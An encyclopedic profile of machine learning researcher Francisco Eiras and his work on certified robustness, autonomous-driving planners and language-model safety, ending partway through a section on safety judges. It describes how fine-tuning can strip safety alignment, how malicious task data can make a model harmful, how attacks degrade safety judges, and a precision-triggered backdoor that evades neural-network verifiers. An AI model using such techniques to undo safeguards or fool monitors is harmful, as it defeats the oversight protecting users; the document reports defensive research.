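# Francisco Eiras: machine learning researcher on robustness and AI safety

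## Education, career and the questions behind the research

Francisco Girbal Eiras is a machine learning researcher who works on the robustness and safety of neural networks. He spent two years at the British self-driving company Five (also written FiveAI), did a doctorate at the University of Oxford from 2020 to 2024, and then joined Dynamo AI, which tests and monitors generative AI systems for businesses and governments. His papers deal with cars, image classifiers, networks that solve equations from physics, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of them concern when people can trust a learned system in cases they haven't tested.

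A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers supply examples, such as photographs paired with labels, rather than writing the network's rules by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. The network often does well on new examples that resemble the old ones, but it can fail unpredictably on unusual inputs. An attacker can sometimes change an image classifier's answer by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs or conditions change, whether accidentally or deliberately.

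Empirical evaluation checks robustness by testing the model on chosen cases. It works on almost any system and can reveal failures, but passing a thousand tests does not rule out failing the next one. A certificate is a proof that the model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. For a classifier f and a photograph x, a certificate might establish that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every alteration δ of size at most r, including alterations that produce images nobody will ever generate. Some certificates hold only with a stated high probability. Certificates also require a lot of computation, and the regions they cover can be small. Someone must also define "correct" mathematically, which is easy enough for "the label does not change" but very hard for "the answer is harmless".

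Eiras has worked on both sides of that divide. A 2025 speaker biography from OWASP, a software security foundation, describes his doctoral research as "bridging certifiable and empirical best-effort machine learning".

### From Lisbon to Oxford

According to his August 2025 CV, Eiras earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering at Técnico Lisboa (2013 to 2016), finishing in the top 2% of his class, and then went on exchange to EPFL in Lausanne from September 2016 to February 2017. He spent the spring and summer of 2017 as a research assistant at the Institute for Systems and Robotics, estimating the pose of omnidirectional cameras from vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet. That work led to a 2018 paper at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. From October 2017 to September 2018 he did a master's in computer science at Oxford, graduating with distinction.

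Eiras worked as a research engineer at Five, which Bosch later acquired, from September 2018 to September 2020, and led the development of motion planning algorithms. He was already interested in proof, and his homepage lists a 2019 paper with the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska on driver assistance systems that are "correct by construction", meaning that designers derive the system from a formal specification instead of checking it afterwards. In 2020, he wrote PaRoT, a framework for training networks to be robust, with Edward Ayers, Majd Hawasly and Iain Whiteside.

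Eiras did his DPhil at Oxford from October 2020 to October 2024, supervised by Philip Torr, Adel Bibi and M. Pawan Kumar of Google DeepMind. According to the University of Oxford's profile *Francisco Girbal Eiras*, which still describes him as a student, he was at Linacre College and in the Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), and Five paid for part of the degree. His project, "Scaling-up Robust Deep Learning", aimed to develop efficient optimisation algorithms for verifying neural networks.

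Eiras also returned to Five twice as an intern. From June to September 2021 he worked on randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which yields a robustness certificate. From December 2022 to June 2023 he worked on finding the exact outline of the object that a sentence refers to, using few or no labelled examples. This is a computer vision task with no direct link to certificates.

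### Planning the next eight seconds

The work at Five is a useful example of what a guarantee can and cannot cover, because the planners are simple to describe and the drawbacks are openly reported in the papers.

A motion planner decides where a car should be over the next few seconds. Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues (2020), in *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving*, treated the decision as an optimisation problem. Their planner picks 40 future states of the car, 0.2 seconds apart, along with the steering and acceleration that lead from each state to the next, and looks for the plan with the lowest cost:

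J = Σₖ Σᵢ ωᵢ θᵢ(zₖ, uₖ)

Here zₖ is the car's position, heading and speed at step k, and uₖ is its steering and acceleration. Each θᵢ penalises something undesirable, such as missing the target speed, drifting from the route or accelerating hard, and ωᵢ is the weight on that penalty. Avoiding collisions is a hard constraint rather than a term in the cost, so it can't be traded for comfort or progress. At every step, the car's corners must stay on the road and outside an ellipse around every other road user. The ellipse grows with the uncertainty about where that road user will be.

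The problem is difficult because it has many separate local solutions. A car behind a parked van can pull out now or wait for oncoming traffic to pass, and a solver tends to return whichever plan is near its starting guess. It may also find no plan even when a safe one exists, and the car then needs a fallback such as emergency braking. The starting guess therefore matters a great deal, and the two-stage design is a way to produce a good one.

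The planner begins with a simplified version of the problem, a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP). It represents the car as a point and other vehicles as enlarged rectangles, and it replaces the steering model with a linear one, plus a rule that the car cannot move sideways without also moving forwards. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 encode the either-or choices, for instance that a car level with another vehicle must be clear of it to the side. In theory, solvers can search all the combinations and get as close as desired to the best one. To save time, the planner works through a series of short overlapping windows, so that guarantee no longer holds for the whole eight seconds. The result is a rough path that a real car could follow only approximately. The nonlinear programming stage (NLP) starts from this path and solves the full problem, with the car's true shape and a realistic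 steering model, to produce a smooth, drivable plan.

Eiras and colleagues tested the two-stage planner in a proprietary simulator on 4,000 randomly generated problems that involved overtaking parked or slow vehicles, with and without oncoming traffic. It solved 98.32% of them, compared with 87.79% for a baseline that went straight to the nonlinear problem, starting each time from its own previous plan. On problems that both solved, the two-stage planner covered about 53 metres in eight seconds and the baseline about 46. The two-stage planner took longer to compute each plan, at 0.92 seconds against 0.56.

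The MILP stage itself probably contributes less than the ten-point gap suggests. On another set of 4,000 problems, the same nonlinear solver solved 95.95% when it started from all zeros and 97.76% when it started from the MILP path. The plans that started from zeros were 11.62% worse on average by the solver's objective. Eiras and colleagues argue that small differences add up over a drive because a car plans repeatedly, and the wider gap to the baseline is consistent with this. All the tests were in simulation, with perfect knowledge of every vehicle's position.

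Slow planning also affects safety. The constraints keep the car away from the predicted movements of other road users, within a stated probability, but those predictions soon become outdated. Frequent replanning reduces this problem, but each plan takes nearly a second, so the car cannot replan often.

In *PILOT*, Pulver, Eiras and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this by training a neural network to imitate the slow planner. Henry Pulver and Ludovico Carozza joined the four people behind the earlier planner for this work. The network receives top-down images of the scene at several future moments, together with numbers such as the car's current speed, and outputs a list of timed positions. Training started from 20,604 problems that the slow planner had solved in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and reduced the squared distance between the network's path and the planner's.

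This kind of imitation is known to compound errors. After a small mistake, the network is in a situation its teacher never encountered, and without an example to follow, it makes a bigger one. The team therefore let PILOT drive in the simulator, had the slow planner solve the situations PILOT reached, added those solutions to the training data and retrained at intervals.

Even then, nobody has to trust the network's path, because at run time the nonlinear stage of the original planner uses it only as a starting guess and corrects it. In effect, the network replaces the MILP stage and leaves the constraint checking unchanged. On problems from a different simulated town, PILOT took 0.12 seconds per plan where the original took 0.87, with almost the same optimization cost (0.58 against 0.57). The reported rate of convergence was 96.8%, against 99.2% for the original. Starting instead from the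 crude guess that the car holds its speed and heading gave 95.3%, so the network's main benefit is speed, which lets the car replan about eight times a second instead of about once.

When Pulver and colleagues used the network's path without the optimiser's correction, it broke the constraints more often, especially the one that requires a car to be physically able to follow the path. With the optimiser, the plan meets every constraint whenever the solver converges, which it fails to do in a few percent of cases. Even when it converges, the guarantee covers other road users only if they move as the prediction module expects.

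### The thesis

PILOT puts a checkable layer around a network without examining the network itself. Eiras examined networks themselves in his doctoral work. In his four-part thesis, *Towards trustworthy machine learning models in vision, physics, and language applications* (2025), which Oxford's archive received that September, he aims to certify robustness or, "at a minimum", to provide strong empirical evaluations of robustness and safety.

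- For image classifiers, it extends randomized smoothing, including through a method named ANCER that lets the certified region reach further in some directions than in others.
- For physics, it gives a general way to bound a network's partial derivatives (how fast the output changes as each input changes), and uses it to certify physics-informed neural networks, which engineers train to satisfy a differential equation so that they approximate its solution.
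- For language models, it examines how fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, can create safety risks, and how to reduce them.
- The last part turns from methods to policy and considers what open-source generative AI models could do for trustworthiness.

Only the parts of the doctorate on vision and physics offer certificates, although it began as a project on verification. His talks show roughly when his focus changed. In July 2023 he was presenting "Towards Certified Machine Learning" at Columbia, New York University, Berkeley and Stanford. By February 2024 he was speaking about the risk of fine-tuning closed language models at a conference of the Oxford AI Society. A plausible reason for the change is that nobody has a formula for a harmless answer, so testing is often the best available method for language models.

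Eiras's collaborators changed with the subject. Motasem Alfarra, Puneet Dokania and Bernard Ghanem worked with him and his supervisors on ANCER, and Rudy Bunel and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham on the physics papers. Aleksandar Petrov, a fellow researcher at Oxford, worked with him across subjects. Petrov led a 2023 paper on certificates for ensembles (groups of models that vote), then worked with Eiras on the fine-tuning study and the open-source papers. Bertie Vidgen, Trevor Darrell and Jakob Foerster were among the many others on the open-source work. Eliott Zemour, Eric Lin and Vaikkunth Mugunthan worked with him on a 2025 paper about safety judges (language models that decide whether another model's output is harmful), according to dblp's bibliography page, *Francisco Girbal Eiras*.

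### Recognition and the move to Dynamo AI

Two papers, one technical and one a position paper, brought Eiras formal recognition. "Provably Correct Physics-Informed Neural Networks" won an Outstanding Paper Award from the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, at a 2023 workshop on formal verification. The workshop was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. A year later, ICML chose the position paper, "Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI", for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive.

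Eiras started at Dynamo AI in November 2024. As of August 2025, his CV listed him as an ML Research Scientist working on compliance and safety evaluations of generative AI, mainly large language models. The company's customers want to know whether a system is safe enough to deploy. In April 2026, Dynamo AI (2026) described its product as a platform for evaluating, guarding and observing generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks somewhat independently) in "critical sectors".

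The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) also has a page about Eiras, *Francisco Eiras* (2025), dated 26 April 2025. It lists him as a "Contributor" and gives a short biography but does not specify his contribution, so it is evidence of little more than some involvement.

A month later, on 30 May 2025, Eiras presented "Know Thy Judge: Uncovering Vulnerabilities of AI Evaluators" at the OWASP Global AppSec EU conference in Barcelona with Zemour and Dan Ross, who led AI compliance strategy at Dynamo AI. The audience was mostly software security professionals. The talk concerned safety judges, the tools companies use to check their own models' outputs because human experts are too slow and expensive to read them all. According to OWASP's (2025) abstract, developers had typically validated popular judges on narrow datasets, with few kinds of attack and limited human checking. Small changes to the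 data, or an attack aimed at the judge itself, can make a judge much worse at detecting harmful output. A company may then record a low attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, because its judge missed the failures.

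## Mathematical guarantees for neural networks

Even a perfect safety judge can only assess the answers somebody has collected. In his doctoral work on certificates, Eiras tried to avoid relying on chosen cases, first for image classifiers and then for networks that solve differential equations.

### Randomized smoothing

An image classifier can have millions of weights, so it is usually infeasible to compute exactly how its output changes when an image is altered slightly. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network f as a black box. It builds a second classifier, g, from f, and the mathematical guarantees apply to g.

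For a photograph x, g(x) is the class that the classifier f returns most often on noisy copies of x. The noise is normally distributed, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every pixel. A small deliberate alteration to x barely changes how often f returns each class, because the noise is much larger than the alteration.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large an alteration δ the vote can withstand. The answer stays the same whenever the length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is less than

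R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B is that for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with probability p below it. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a change of size R could change one value by 0.64, or a hundred values by 0.064 each.

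The proof is based on the worst case. Of all the classifiers that pick the winning class on 90% of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, an alteration of length ‖δ‖ lowers the winning share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. In the example, a length of 0.64 lowers it to Φ(0) = 0.5, which is a tie. Any other classifier with the same vote keeps at least as large a share, so the theorem needs no assumptions about f. Enlarging the ball would require knowing more about f, because for every δ longer than R, the smoothed answer changes for some classifier with the same vote.

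Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to put a lower limit on p_A, and they set p_B to 1 − p_A. This leaves at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The best classifier for a radius of 3.0 was correct and certified on 12% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 44%.

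### ANCER: fitting an ellipsoid to each input

The certified region is a ball, so the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes limits how far the region extends in every direction. A classifier might be very sensitive to some changes in an image and almost unaffected by others. The ball must exclude the changes that alter the answer, so it also excludes many harmless changes of the same size.

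With equal noise on every pixel and no further knowledge of f, a ball is the best available shape. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, therefore changed the noise. (The journal TMLR published the paper in 2022; the figures here are from the 2021 version.) They gave each pixel value i its own standard deviation σᵢ and proved that the answer holds for every δ with

√(Σᵢ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

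This region is an ellipsoid, and it becomes the earlier ball when all the σᵢ are equal. Suppose an image has only two pixels and f's output barely depends on the second, so that raising the second pixel's noise from 0.5 to 1.0 leaves p_A at 0.9 and p_B at 0.1. The right-hand side is 1.28, so the ellipse reaches 0.64 in the first direction and 1.28 in the second. Its area is about 2.58, twice the circle's 1.29. The guarantee now covers a change of 1.0 to the second pixel alone, which is well outside the circle.

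Ellipsoids are harder to compare than balls because two of them can overlap without either containing the other. Their volumes can always be compared, but volume grows very quickly with axis length in high dimensions. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has 3,072 values, so lengthening every axis by 10% multiplies the volume by about 10¹²⁷. Eiras and colleagues therefore report a "proxy radius", the right-hand side of the inequality times the geometric mean of the σᵢ. It equals the ordinary radius for a ball and is about 0.91 for the ellipse above.

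An attacker can target an ellipsoid's shortest axis however large its volume, so ANCER's optimisation problem is to find the largest ellipsoid by volume that contains the best ball for the same input. In practice, the method starts with all the σᵢ equal, at the best value for that input. It then adjusts them over 100 steps, using an objective that rewards both volume and the length of the shortest axis, and never lets any σᵢ fall below its starting value. Finally, it computes the certificate from the usual 100,000 noisy copies of the input.

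For CIFAR-10 networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the average certified radius was 0.72 with one fixed noise level and 1.12 with the best ball for each input. The largest ball inside ANCER's ellipsoid averaged 1.45, and the ellipsoid's proxy radius averaged 1.77. On ImageNet the four figures were 1.10, 1.23, 1.81 and 1.98. Part of the improvement over fixed noise therefore comes from tailoring the noise to each input, which the ball method also does. Searching for a large ellipsoid also found larger balls than searching for balls directly, which is a little surprising.

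The pattern didn't hold with a different training method on CIFAR-10, where ANCER certified 34% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 40% for the best ball per input and 37% for fixed noise. Eiras and colleagues also tested a version that measures alterations by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. On ImageNet, its proxy radius doubled to 1.51, but its average radius was almost identical to that of the per-input method (0.730 against 0.729), so the guarantee in the worst direction barely improved.

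Choosing the noise separately for each input also creates a problem, because the certificate at x applies only to the classifier that uses x's noise. An altered image x + δ gets its own noise, and so in effect a different classifier, which the certificate at x does not cover. To keep the certificates sound, the system must store every input it has certified, along with the predicted class and the certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different class, the system abstains. If only the new input's region overlaps such a stored region, the system shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap.

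The stored data grows with use, and so does the time needed to check it. The order of the inputs can also matter, because if an altered image arrives before the original, the system may refuse to classify the original. Overlaps were rare in the experiments, and the reported results count every overlap as an abstention. Certification with ANCER took 147 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 110 for fixed noise. ANCER also has to certify an image to classify it, whereas with fixed noise, Cohen and colleagues could skip the certificate and classify an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies. Eiras and colleagues recommend ANCER for offline uses where speed isn't critical.

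### Ensembles

Averaging several classifiers often improves accuracy, but *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) found that it usually doesn't improve certificates much and sometimes makes them far worse. If all the members are equally sensitive to changes in the input, the certificate depends on the gap between the ensemble's top two scores. Suppose one member gives class A a score of 0.9 and class B 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Each has a wide gap, but their average is a tie, so the ensemble has no certificate. If every member has the same top class, the ensemble is certified against at least every alteration that all of them are certified against, but it can't be more accurate than they are. The best case is a shared top class with different runners-up, because averaging lowers the runners-up's scores. The possible gain shrinks as the members improve. With ten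 classes, a best member's gap of 0.2 can grow to at most 0.56, and a gap of 0.8 to at most 0.89. In all the real ensembles tested, the ensemble's certificate was smaller than those of its members on more than half of the inputs. The analysis uses only limits on how fast each member's scores can change, and the paper acknowledges that other certification methods might give stronger guarantees.

### Certifying networks that solve equations

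An image certificate covers a small neighbourhood of one photograph, whereas the aim in the physics work was to cover the whole range of inputs the network would be used on.

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. Burgers' equation, which appears in models of fluids and traffic, describes a quantity u that depends on time t and position x:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x² = 0

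A physics-informed neural network takes t and x as inputs and outputs an estimate of u. Substituting that estimate into the left-hand side of the equation gives the residual, which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation exactly. Training reduces the residual at a sample of points and fits the network to the known starting values and the conditions at the edges. These networks are attractive because, once trained, they can be much faster than conventional solvers. For an equation describing contaminants spreading through groundwater, a conventional solver took about 60 seconds and a trained network took less than 0.003 seconds.

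A low residual at the sampled points does not guarantee a low residual between them, because the network can have a narrow spike there. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) found that the largest squared residual of a published network for the groundwater equation was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points but 21.09 among a million. The paper appeared at ICML in 2024, and an earlier version, "Provably Correct Physics-Informed Neural Networks", had won the workshop award in 2023.

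Their method, ∂-CROWN, extends CROWN, an existing technique for bounding a network's output. Over a limited range of inputs, CROWN encloses the curve of each neuron's activation function, here tanh, between two straight lines. Carrying these lines through all the layers gives two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output. The extreme values of a linear function over a box are at the corners, so they are easy to find.

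The residual also contains derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivative of a network is a product with one factor per layer, and each factor combines fixed weights with the slope of tanh at that layer. CROWN has already bounded the inputs to each tanh, which bounds its slope. ∂-CROWN also encloses the slopes between straight lines and works through the layers to get linear bounds on the first derivatives. It does the same with the curvature of tanh to bound the second derivatives. Finally, it combines all the terms of the equation, using standard linear bounds for products such as u ∂u/∂x.

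These bounds are valid but loose, partly because the method relaxes each piece separately. A cruder calculation shows how this loosens a bound and how splitting the input range tightens it. For x between 0 and 1, each factor of x(1 − x) is at most 1, so bounding the factors separately gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. If we split the range in half, one factor is at most 0.5 in each half, and the bound drops to 0.5. With four equal intervals, it drops to 0.375.

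∂-CROWN splits the domain in the same way, but greedily. It estimates the true extremes by sampling, finds the piece where the proven bound is furthest from that estimate, divides that piece and bounds the new ones. The overall bound is the worst bound among the pieces. Sampling only affects where the method splits, so a poor sample wastes time but doesn't invalidate the proof.

Eiras and colleagues tested four equations and used two million splits for each residual, on a laptop processor.

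| Equation | Largest squared residual in a million samples | Certified upper bound | Time for the residual bound | Mean error of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.018 | 0.103 | 280,000 s (about 3 days) | 0.0006 |
| Schrödinger (quantum systems) | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 1,200,000 s (about 14 days) | 0.0017 |
| Allen–Cahn (alloys separating) | 10.76 | 10.84 | 670,000 s (about 8 days) | 0.0079 |
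| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 21.09 | 21.34 | 2,400,000 s (about 28 days) | 0.099 |

The true maximum lies between the sampled value and the certified bound. These are within about 1% of each other for the last two equations, but differ by factors of roughly six and seven for the first two. Bounding the initial and boundary conditions was much quicker, taking 40 minutes or less each. Proving the Burgers network's residual bound took several hundred times as long as training the network, which took about 13 minutes. Most of the bound's tightness came from that long run. When Eiras and colleagues stopped after 10,000 seconds, the bound was still 13, though two older techniques, LiRPA and interval bound propagation, gave much looser bounds of 178 and 2,780.

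A bound on the residual does not directly bound the error of the solution, and the paper offers no formal link between the two. For the Allen–Cahn network, the squared residual exceeds 10 somewhere in the domain, yet the mean solution error is below 0.01. The relationship depends on the equation. For example, suppose a network approximating the solution of du/dt = λu starts from the right value but has a constant residual of 0.01. After one unit of time, its error is (0.01/λ)(e^λ − 1), which is about 0.001 when λ = −10 and about 22 when λ = 10, because the second equation amplifies errors.

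For Burgers' equation, Eiras and colleagues compared networks from different stages of training against a numerical solver and found that the largest residual and the largest solution error tended to fall together. This is encouraging for that equation, but the evidence is only empirical.

Proofs about the solution itself need stronger assumptions. *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) derives a rigorous bound on the prediction error for ordinary differential equations, which have a single independent variable, and tests it on two toy problems. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error at individual points, also under conditions on the system of equations. ∂-CROWN applies to a much wider range of equations, but its guarantees are less directly useful than bounds on the solution's error.

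### Limits of certification

The physics networks were tiny by current standards. The one for Burgers' equation had two inputs and eight hidden layers of 20 neurons. Eiras and colleagues expect the bounds to be looser for deeper networks and for equations with higher derivatives, so these would need more splitting. Some of this difficulty is fundamental. For common networks, deciding exactly whether any change of a given size to the input changes the answer is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. Smoothing works on much larger networks, but it requires running the network many times per input and leaves a small chance of error.

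Certificates also cover narrow properties. In image classification, they establish that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, its certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. The certified regions also bear little relation to everyday changes. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels usually alters it by far more than 0.64, though a person would hardly notice.

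The network described in a proof also differs from the one a computer runs. Proofs usually treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the precision and the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, but it equals 1 in 64-bit.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added backdoors to a small network that reads handwritten digits, using neurons that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and trigger wrong answers. One version's accuracy fell from 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic to 0.11% in 32-bit. They then tested eight well-known verifiers, programs that prove properties of networks, on the backdoored networks. All eight caught the easiest backdoor but missed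 both the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three based on the order of addition.

This doesn't mean that existing certificates are generally false, because Szász and colleagues built their networks to deceive verifiers. The hardest order-based backdoor never activated in any of the eight computing set-ups they tried, but the precision backdoor did, so the danger is real when a network's supplier may be dishonest. The attack could in principle also affect ∂-CROWN, since two of the verifiers that failed belong to the CROWN family, although nobody tested ∂-CROWN. Smoothing is probably less exposed to this attack if it samples the network on the hardware that will run it. Szász and colleagues suggest that a sound verifier would have to follow the exact precision and order of operations of the deployed system, but they don't offer one.

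By 2026 the certificates that needed the least computation came from networks designed to be certifiable. Brau and colleagues describe ways to build a network whose scores provably change no faster than its input. If the top score leads the next by a margin M, the answer cannot change within a radius of M/√2. A margin of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.64, as in the smoothing example, but it takes only one run of the network and carries no chance of sampling error. Training still has to produce large margins, because small ones give valid certificates whose radii are too small to be useful.

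The approach works best for convolutional networks, a common design for images. It doesn't carry over easily to transformers, the design behind large language models, because their standard attention layers have no fixed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at comparable radii. Eiras's work on language models relies on testing.

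## Experiments on the safety of language models

Developers train a large language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, and then learns to follow instructions. Safety alignment is the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A business that wants the model for one job, such as sorting customer complaints, can then fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of that job. Fine-tuning usually minimises

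L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a request in the business's data, yᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. If none of the answers is a refusal, nothing in this sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Changes that help with the new job can therefore weaken the safety training.

Researchers measure the damage with the attack success rate. The result depends on which harmful requests are in the test set and on the safety judge that usually decides whether the model's answers are harmful.

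### Accident and misuse

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on broad sets of harmless instructions and answers could undo safety alignment. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same happens with task-specific data, where each question has a clear right answer, as in a multiple-choice test. They used seven such datasets, mainly with LLaMA-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. They also tested GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune but not download. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

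Ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 0% on a test set called Harmful Instructions, and Eiras and colleagues concluded that ordinary users are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident with this kind of data. They also found that a malicious user could prepare innocuous-looking task data that made a model much more dangerous while it still performed reasonably well on the task.

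### Paraphrase

One existing defence mixes safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the user's data. Refusals then count towards L, so fine-tuning encourages the model to keep refusing. This works best when the provider runs the fine-tuning and controls its data, as in *Mimicking User Data*, an earlier version of the study presented at ICML in 2024. Nobody can impose this defence on a person who fine-tunes downloaded weights.

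Safety examples usually look nothing like the user's data. They might be short conversational questions, while the user's examples all have a passage, a question and a list of options. A model trained on both can learn to refuse when a request looks like the safety examples and to answer whenever it looks like the task. It may then pass an ordinary safety test and still comply with a harmful request in the task's format.

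Eiras and colleagues proposed a defence called Paraphrase, in which a language model rewrites each safety example to match the format and style of the user's data. If the user's examples have a question, some options and a short answer, the rewritten example has a harmful question in the same layout and a refusal in place of the answer. The provider mixes the rewritten examples into the user's data and fine-tunes as usual. The format no longer helps the fine-tuned model predict whether to refuse, so it has to rely on the content of the request.

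On GPT-3.5, with 10% safety data, Paraphrase kept the attack success rate at 0% in every condition, while the same proportion of ordinary safety data allowed rates of up to 23.85%.

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of Paraphrase. Models trained with it refused more requests than models trained with the other defences, which is a nuisance if the extra requests are harmless. The provider must also rewrite the safety examples for each user, and the method might introduce a new weakness.

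### Later work on fine-tuning

Later research supports the idea behind Paraphrase fairly well. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, on 10,000 instructions in the style of either lists or poems, and added 50 safety examples. Ordinary safety examples helped with the lists, but only examples in the same style as the fine-tuning data fully preserved safety in both cases.

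The finding about ordinary users has held up less well. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including maths, translation and medical questions. Safety fell much further on most tasks when they raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, from 0.00002 to 0.0002. The higher rate also usually improved results on the task, which gives ordinary users a good reason to choose it. Mistral 7B answered 65.5% of the harmful requests in one test set before any fine-tuning, and it became substantially less safe even at the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier work underestimated the risk because it used low learning rates and models with stronger safety training.

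Other studies also found that fine-tuning can accidentally damage safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless data, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. However, the paper links to the version of LLaMA-2 that Meta released without safety training for chat, so it may have started from a different model than Eiras and colleagues did. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often made attacks more successful across five families of models.

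Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They followed four models through five passes over the training data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later, and the two larger models finished about as safe as they had started. The 0% result therefore seems to hold for some well-aligned models under some settings, but it doesn't show that task-specific fine-tuning is safe in general.

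Zhang and colleagues also retested Paraphrase with only 1% safety data, drawn from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests. "Random" means the safety examples were chosen at random and not rewritten.

| Safety data | Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
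| None | – | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails | Random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails | Paraphrase | 20.5 | 17.7 | 72.6 |
| BeaverTails | DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis | Random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis | Paraphrase | 6.1 | 9.6 | 30.1 |
| Aegis | DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Paraphrase did better than random examples in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that matching the format helps. But its results were still far from 0%, and when it was used with BeaverTails, Llama 3 was no safer than with no safety data. The GPT-3.5 experiment used a different model, different test requests and a different amount of safety data, so the two sets of figures don't directly conflict.

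DataRx chooses examples that teach the model something it lacks. It compares the network's internal activity on a harmful request in two cases, once with the reference answer from the safety collection and once with the model's own answer. The score is

R(reference answer) − R(model's own answer)

where R measures how much closer the activity is to the average for refusals than to the average for harmful compliance. A high score means that the reference answer refuses and the model currently doesn't. Part of DataRx's advantage probably comes from a simpler step, because it considers only examples that contain refusals. BeaverTails is noisy, and one of its "safety" answers discusses how to get a friend to eat an insect. Changing the format of such an example doesn't turn it into a refusal.

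Other defences act on the weights. *SafeGene* uses adapters, small sets of additional weights that developers can reuse, and reports far fewer successful attacks. An older method, SafeLoRA, uses the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment to estimate which weight changes make it safe, and adjusts fine-tuning changes that depart too far from them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy from SafeLoRA varied a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 67.8%. On science questions, even the safest version reduced harmful answers only from 3.6% to 3.3%, and accuracy fell by six points.

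### Testing the judges

All these percentages depend on a judge, and Eiras studied such judges after joining Dynamo AI. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four that anyone can download: HarmBench's judge, ShieldGemma, LLaMA Guard 3 and WildGuard. The paper appeared at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop on disappointing results in deep learning.

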